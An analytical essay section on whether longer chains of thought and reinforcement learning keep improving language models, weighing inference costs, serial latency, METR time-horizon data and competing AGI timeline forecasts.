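A method can raise the best performance a model can reach or only help it get there sooner, and it can be hard to tell which from a short experiment. The table compares the standard run with three variations.

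| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit of about 14,000 tokens | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Limit of about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The margin of error for the ceiling is about two points. Runs with longer chains or larger batches performed worse at first but better in the end. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so some of the apparent limit of reinforcement learning comes from the starting model.

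Other choices mostly changed the speed. They included how the software averages the loss, which problems it repeats, and whether it divides advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does and Dr. GRPO does not. The researchers compared three versions of this last choice, and all performed about equally well.

The distinction between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that only speed the climb is not firm. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of an early version of their method, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. The extra precision reduces small mismatches between the software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model. But removing it from the finished method made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Similarly, the loss had seemed to affect the ceiling strongly in earlier tests, but replacing the finished method's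 loss with DAPO's left the ceiling about the same and only slowed the climb. The ceiling seems to depend on the whole combination of choices, and one good choice can make up for the lack of another.

These curves flatten much sooner than OpenAI's. In the standard run, a tenfold increase in compute around the midpoint takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain, whereas o1 and o3 together kept improving as compute grew by a factor of 10,000. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 or so problems. OpenAI may have kept its curve rising by adding harder problems, allowing longer chains or improving the underlying model, but it has published too little to confirm this.

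### Training reports from 2026

In 2026, two developers published training curves that show no sign of levelling off. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that accuracy rose log-linearly over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, meaning that each doubling of the steps added about the same number of percentage points. The model had seen no examples of long reasoning beforehand. Meta reports the same pattern for Muse Spark, on both its training problems and problems kept out of training.

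Pretraining Microsoft AI's model took an estimated 7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This follows from its roughly 35 billion active parameters, its 33.55 trillion training tokens, and the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. A comparable estimate for reinforcement learning would require knowing how many answers the model wrote and how long they were. Meta reports the amount of its reinforcement learning only in steps and gives no compute figure.

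Plotting scores against training steps can make the returns to compute look better than they are. R1-Zero's chains grew steadily during training, so each step took more compute than the last. If chain length grows in proportion to the number of steps, ten times as many steps need about 100 times as much compute. A score that rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in steps would then rise by only five for every tenfold increase in compute. This could explain part of the shallow slope that Ord found for o1. If so, developers could get more improvement from the same compute by keeping chains short during training, as long as the model didn't need the extra length.

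Ord suggests another cause, that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the whole curve to the right. The curve would become shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training, as it does when chains get longer and each still receives a single reward.

### The falling cost of inference

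The cost of long chains would matter less if it fell quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the difficult math problems in FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

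Several improvements contribute to this fall. Developers use distillation to make smaller models that match earlier large ones, and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software and newer chips also lower the cost of each token.

Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, it would cost $2,000 after two years. Even $50,000 might be acceptable if a person would charge more for the same work.

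The fall in cost may not last. Epoch AI expects models below some size to be too small for general work, however well developers distil them. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measurements may overstate how far costs have fallen.

Ord and Epoch AI differ partly because Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest capabilities, while Epoch AI's figures show how fast older ones become cheap. If a new generation of tasks arrives every year and needs ten times as much inference as the last, and the price of inference falls tenfold a year, the newest tasks will stay equally expensive.

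### Waiting time

Cheaper computation does not necessarily make a long chain faster, because the forward passes still have to run one after another. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take a little over three minutes, a million take about five and a half hours, and 100 million take about 23 days.

Adding chips speeds up a single chain of thought only up to a point. For each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and pass results from layer to layer. When this work is divided among more chips, they spend more of their time exchanging results. Extra chips are much more useful for serving other users, whose chains don't depend on this one.

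Waiting for answers also slows reinforcement learning, because a program can't score them until the model finishes writing them. If each answer were 100,000 tokens long, writing one at 50 tokens per second would take 33 minutes. Repeating that for each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take about eight months, even if the model wrote all of each step's answers in parallel.

Developers can save time by generating answers and updating the model at the same time. In the smaller experiments by Khatri and colleagues, 64 chips generated answers while 16 others updated the model. As soon as an update was ready, the generating chips switched to the new version, even in the middle of an answer. The researchers let training run up to eight updates ahead of generation. This method reached about the same accuracy with much less compute than finishing a whole batch of answers before training on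 it, because fewer chips sat idle. But it doesn't shorten any single chain, and training on answers from a version of the model that is too old can make learning less reliable.

### What parallel sampling can replace

Sampling many answers in parallel uses more compute but adds little waiting time. Epoch AI notes that Ord's figures mostly leave this out, so the returns to inference may be better than he estimates. How much parallel sampling helps depends on how the system chooses among the answers.

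The simplest method is to sample several answers and choose the most common one. If a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, more attempts make the majority more likely to be wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than any wrong answer.

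A reliable checker, which pass@k assumes, does better than a vote because it can pick out a correct answer even if only one of 64 attempts succeeds.

Neither method helps if every attempt is too short. Suppose a calculation has 100,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the model can carry out only 10,000 before it has to answer. A thousand attempts would all stop a tenth of the way through. To finish, a system has to pass unfinished work from one attempt to the next, which makes the process serial again.

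Agents that divide a task between them can achieve more than agents that only vote on an answer. Meta found that several Muse Spark agents working together outperformed a single agent that thought for longer, with a similar waiting time. Muse Spark's multi-agent mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects.

The serial part of a task limits how much time splitting the work among agents can save. If a fifth of the work has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, ten agents finish in 28% of the time one agent would take. A thousand agents would still need just over 20%. To get below 20%, the model would have to write faster or find a solution with fewer steps that must happen in order.

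## What this implies for capability forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in the length of tasks models can complete. Whether the trend continues depends partly on whether models can keep lengthening their serial reasoning. Forecasters looking at similar benchmark results disagree about this by a decade or more.

### An argument for slow progress

*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues in detail that progress will be slow. Its author expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take more than ten years, and perhaps fifteen. The author used AGI to mean AI that can outdo what a smart person could work out in ten years, rather than in ten minutes.

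The argument starts from the idea that people use two separate abilities in intellectual work. Thought generation is unconscious and supplies ideas. Thought assessment is deliberate, as when someone mulls over an idea and gradually realises that it is worse than it seemed. The author thinks language models have an excellent generator but no specialised assessor, so they resemble a knowledgeable person who gives the first answer that comes to mind.

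A generator can still reason in steps by reading back what it has written, but one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The essay illustrates this with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. The task is to choose numbers so that four adjacent cards each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three each have neighbours that differ.

Suppose the four cards are in positions 2 to 5. The neighbours of card 2 match, so cards 1 and 3 are the same. Likewise, 2 matches 4, 3 matches 5, and 4 matches 6. Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore share one number, and cards 2, 4 and 6 share another. These two numbers must differ, and card 7 must differ from both. One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.

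In April 2023, GPT-4 immediately guessed a wrong answer to the puzzle. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning and occasionally succeeded. By early 2025, an ordinary DeepSeek model was checking its conclusions and trying again, though its final answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle. The author guessed that the best models could now manage about four dependent steps and that AGI might need a thousand, but admitted making these numbers up.

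The forecast also depends on how difficulty grows. In the discussion below the essay, the author suggested that it grows exponentially with the length of an argument. If each extra step made a problem twice as hard, and a model's underlying ability doubled every six months, the model could handle only one more step every six months. The author accepted that task lengths would grow somewhat faster than this, because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps, but did not expect them to keep doubling on a fixed schedule.

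Whether difficulty grows exponentially depends on when a model can catch its mistakes. In the earlier example of a 50-step problem with 70% accuracy per step, a model that can check only its final answer needs about 56 million attempts at the whole problem. If it can check each step and redo the ones that fail, it needs about 71 single-step attempts in total, and a problem twice as long takes only twice as many. The premise about difficulty therefore depends on the claim about assessment, since it holds only if the model can't judge unfinished work.

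### Replies

The author's evidence for exponential difficulty was that DeepSeek's model kept rechecking results it already had right. One commenter replied that DeepSeek's training gave the model no reason to stop early, so the rechecking may not be a sign of difficulty. In later experiments that support this reply, Huang and colleagues trained models to write much shorter chains with about the same accuracy.

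Another commenter estimated that models could do mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes, and that this length was doubling every four to six months. At six months per doubling, models would reach 64-hour problems after seven doublings, or three and a half years. For software, the commenter estimated a current length of about an hour. Another participant thought that was too generous and suggested 15 minutes, but starting four times lower would add only two doublings, or one year.

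Long reasoning may also be a single trick. If a thousand steps need the same skills as three, developers have to train those skills only once. They can compare many attempts at a problem and reinforce the ways of dividing it up that lead to correct answers. The author took this possibility seriously and thought it might be mostly confirmed or refuted within two or three years.

Something like this jump has already happened for carrying out a known plan. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, models could do only a handful of additions without a chain of thought, but hundreds or more with one. However, the researchers gave the models the plan. The card puzzle is short, and it is hard because the model has to find a plan itself.

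Several commenters argued that developers could train assessment like any other ability. They said that transformers had already learned language, vision and games, and that companies with billions to spend would work on assessment once they saw it was holding them back. Someone replied that the field took 61 years, from 1956 to 2017, to arrive at the transformer. It is hard to predict whether developers need another invention, or how long it would take.

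Much of this disagreement is about the brain. The author believes the brain has a lot of specialised machinery for assessing thoughts, while some critics think the cortex is mostly uniform. The author concedes that the essay does not justify its view of the brain. Training experiments are more direct evidence about language models, and suggest that models can learn to do some of this assessment. For example, Setlur and colleagues used worked examples to teach a small model to check its multiplications.

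### Concepts built on concepts

The essay also distinguishes kinds of reasoning by how easy they are to verify. The steps in the card puzzle are easy to check, but it is harder to check a choice of research direction or, without a computer's help, a decision to retreat a bishop in chess. The author thought models might be worst at inventing concepts such as dietary fibre, which groups many different molecules so that people can think more clearly about nutrition.

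Steven Byrnes, who suggested the idea for this part of the essay, distinguished more sharply between following a long argument and building new concepts on old ones. A child learns addition, then multiplication, which relies on addition, and later the distributive law, which relies on both. People can continue like this for years. Language models use the resulting concepts well, but people built them, and the models learned them from training data. Byrnes doubted that models such as o3 could have built them from scratch, and did not expect any model to do so without a different approach to AI. The essay took a middle position, in which the two abilities are related but inventing concepts may be much harder.

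In one of the essay's examples, GPT-4o proved a theorem about abelian groups, a kind of algebraic structure, in two sentences that relied on advanced results such as Pontryagin duality. The proof is short because mathematicians had already done most of the serial reasoning when they developed those results. A model might therefore handle very long arguments that use familiar concepts and still get stuck on research that requires new ones.

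A model's parameters also stay fixed while it reasons, so it can't store a new concept permanently and has to keep it in the text it is currently reading. Some commenters replied that developers could keep training a model as it works, and that adjusting a small share of its parameters would take little compute.

### METR's time horizons

The essay's author knew of no benchmark that measured progress by how long a smart person would need to do a task. METR published one in March 2025. It estimates each model's time horizon on mostly software tasks by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models.

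| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, on which the time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, compared with 165 days on the older set.

These figures are hard to reconcile with models gaining steps at a constant rate. Suppose they did, starting from zero in June 2023, when GPT-4 began to write out its reasoning on the card puzzle. The number of steps would then have grown by a factor of about 1.8 between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the horizon grew by a factor of 18. For both to be true, a task with twice as many steps would have to take people about 30 times as long. Even at the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6, it would have to take them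 11 times as long.

Some forecasters who expected steady doubling also guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, made when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the forecast horizon early that year.

The individual estimates are very uncertain, though. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed few overall. Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

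Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on the chart is less impressive than it looks, and the later growth is more impressive.

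The choice of tasks matters most for the argument about assessment. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits. As a result, the benchmark mostly covers work that is easy to check, which is also where the essay's author expected models to do best.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse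 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This roughly matches the essay's prediction, but results from one point in time don't show whether judgement is improving slowly or only started from a lower level.

### Results in mathematics

Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. A proof is good evidence about long reasoning in one respect, because mathematicians can check it without knowing how it was found. If every step holds, then people, AI or both have put together a long argument without a mistake.

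A proof that an AI helped produce is weaker evidence about what happens in a single chain of thought. "Helped" doesn't specify how the people and the AI divided the work. The finished proof also omits the failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether it came from one very long chain or from thousands of parallel ones with a check at the end.

Mathematics is also one of the subjects where the essay's author expected models to do well, because proofs can be checked. Success there is evidence against the claim that models gain steps one by one. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim, unless a proof introduces a concept that other mathematicians go on to use.

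### Separating the chain of thought from other causes

Even if these results reflect better reasoning, we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from the chain of thought. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, developers also improved pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep notes. An agent that can run its code and read the error messages has an outside check on its work, so better tools could lengthen its time horizon even if its own judgement stayed the same.

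Testing a model without its chain of thought can help estimate what the chain adds. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests of Astra without written reasoning on 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. It clearly improved on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following links from one entry in a list to the next. The tasks were too easy to measure Astra well, so the researchers had to add invented results for longer tasks to get even a rough estimate.

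Some of the recent progress on serial problems therefore seems to come from what the model does within each forward pass. To measure how much comes from the chain of thought, researchers would have to test each new model with and without it on the same tasks. They would also need to remove the tools and fix the number of reasoning tokens. Krishnamurthy and colleagues controlled for much of this in their experiments and used problems with a known number of steps, but they tested a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

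### AI Futures and the horizon trend

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Witkin quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. On a scale like METR's, the scenario had models by late 2026 completing software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 completing tasks that take a person more than a year.

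Small differences in the doubling time change such dates a lot. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Task length at 50% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year | Summer 2028 | Summer 2030 |

The dates in the middle column would be about five months later if the true starting point was 5 hours, and about ten months earlier if it was 66 hours.

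In November 2026, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would probably come in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the project's new forecast as a response to a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that scores on its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

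Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that attribution. Other explanations are possible. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

Forecasters can also use a capability index to estimate time horizons when models become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year then implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's internal figure of 16.4 points implies one about every 3.7 months. Both results assume that the relationship found among earlier models still holds for much longer tasks, which is the point in dispute.

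For AI research to speed itself up as the scenario describes, models would have to take over more than coding. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), those in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some in pretraining had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. If researchers began to credit models with most of the key ideas, the case for an explosion in 2027 would be much stronger and Byrnes's position much weaker. If Anthropic's rate of progress fell back while its researchers used AI as heavily as before, that case would lose its main new support.

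### Ord and a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, because reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason.

Such a slowdown is compatible with fairly short timelines. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, horizons would still grow about 3.3-fold a year, and *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI. Ord's argument is about the cost of further training, whereas the LessWrong essay predicts that the difficulty of longer arguments will grow faster than models improve.

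The evidence so far doesn't settle whether Ord is right. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning that year without any very large jump in what models could do. He had thought a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was plausible. The lack of such a jump fits the poor returns Ord describes. But the horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025, so the extra training may have produced a steady improvement instead of a jump.

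METR's findings at Anthropic are a more serious problem for Ord's forecast. If progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute, better methods must have caused the speedup, and a rule about the returns to compute doesn't account for better methods.

The clearest test of Ord's forecast is the doubling time on a fixed set of long tasks. If it is still about four months at the end of 2027, and reinforcement learning costs at least as much as pretraining, the forecast will have failed. If it returns to seven months or longer while spending keeps growing, Ord will probably have been right about the cause as well.

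### Naam and OpenAI's research tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that models can complete in real work. He uses records published by OpenAI and Google of how well agents do on tasks from the companies' own researchers. From these he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

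Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

A constant gap would also only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months for a factor of 33 (five doublings at four months each). Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

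OpenAI's results on longer tasks look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could complete about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. The length they can complete 80% of the time can grow slowly while the length they can complete less reliably grows quickly, if they fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing background knowledge.

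Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring a training run may take a person hours without requiring many decisions that build on one another, so how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to its serial depth here as well.

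The tasks may have changed over the year. OpenAI warns that researchers may hand over different work as the agents improve. The success rate will understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder problems, and overstate it if they learn which problems suit an agent.

A test that did not depend on what researchers chose to delegate supports Naam's general point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

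Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would test Naam's view more directly. If the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time rose from minutes to several hours within a year, the gap he describes would be closing. If it stayed below an hour while benchmark scores kept climbing, forecasts based on METR's trend would need a much larger correction than a 20-month delay.
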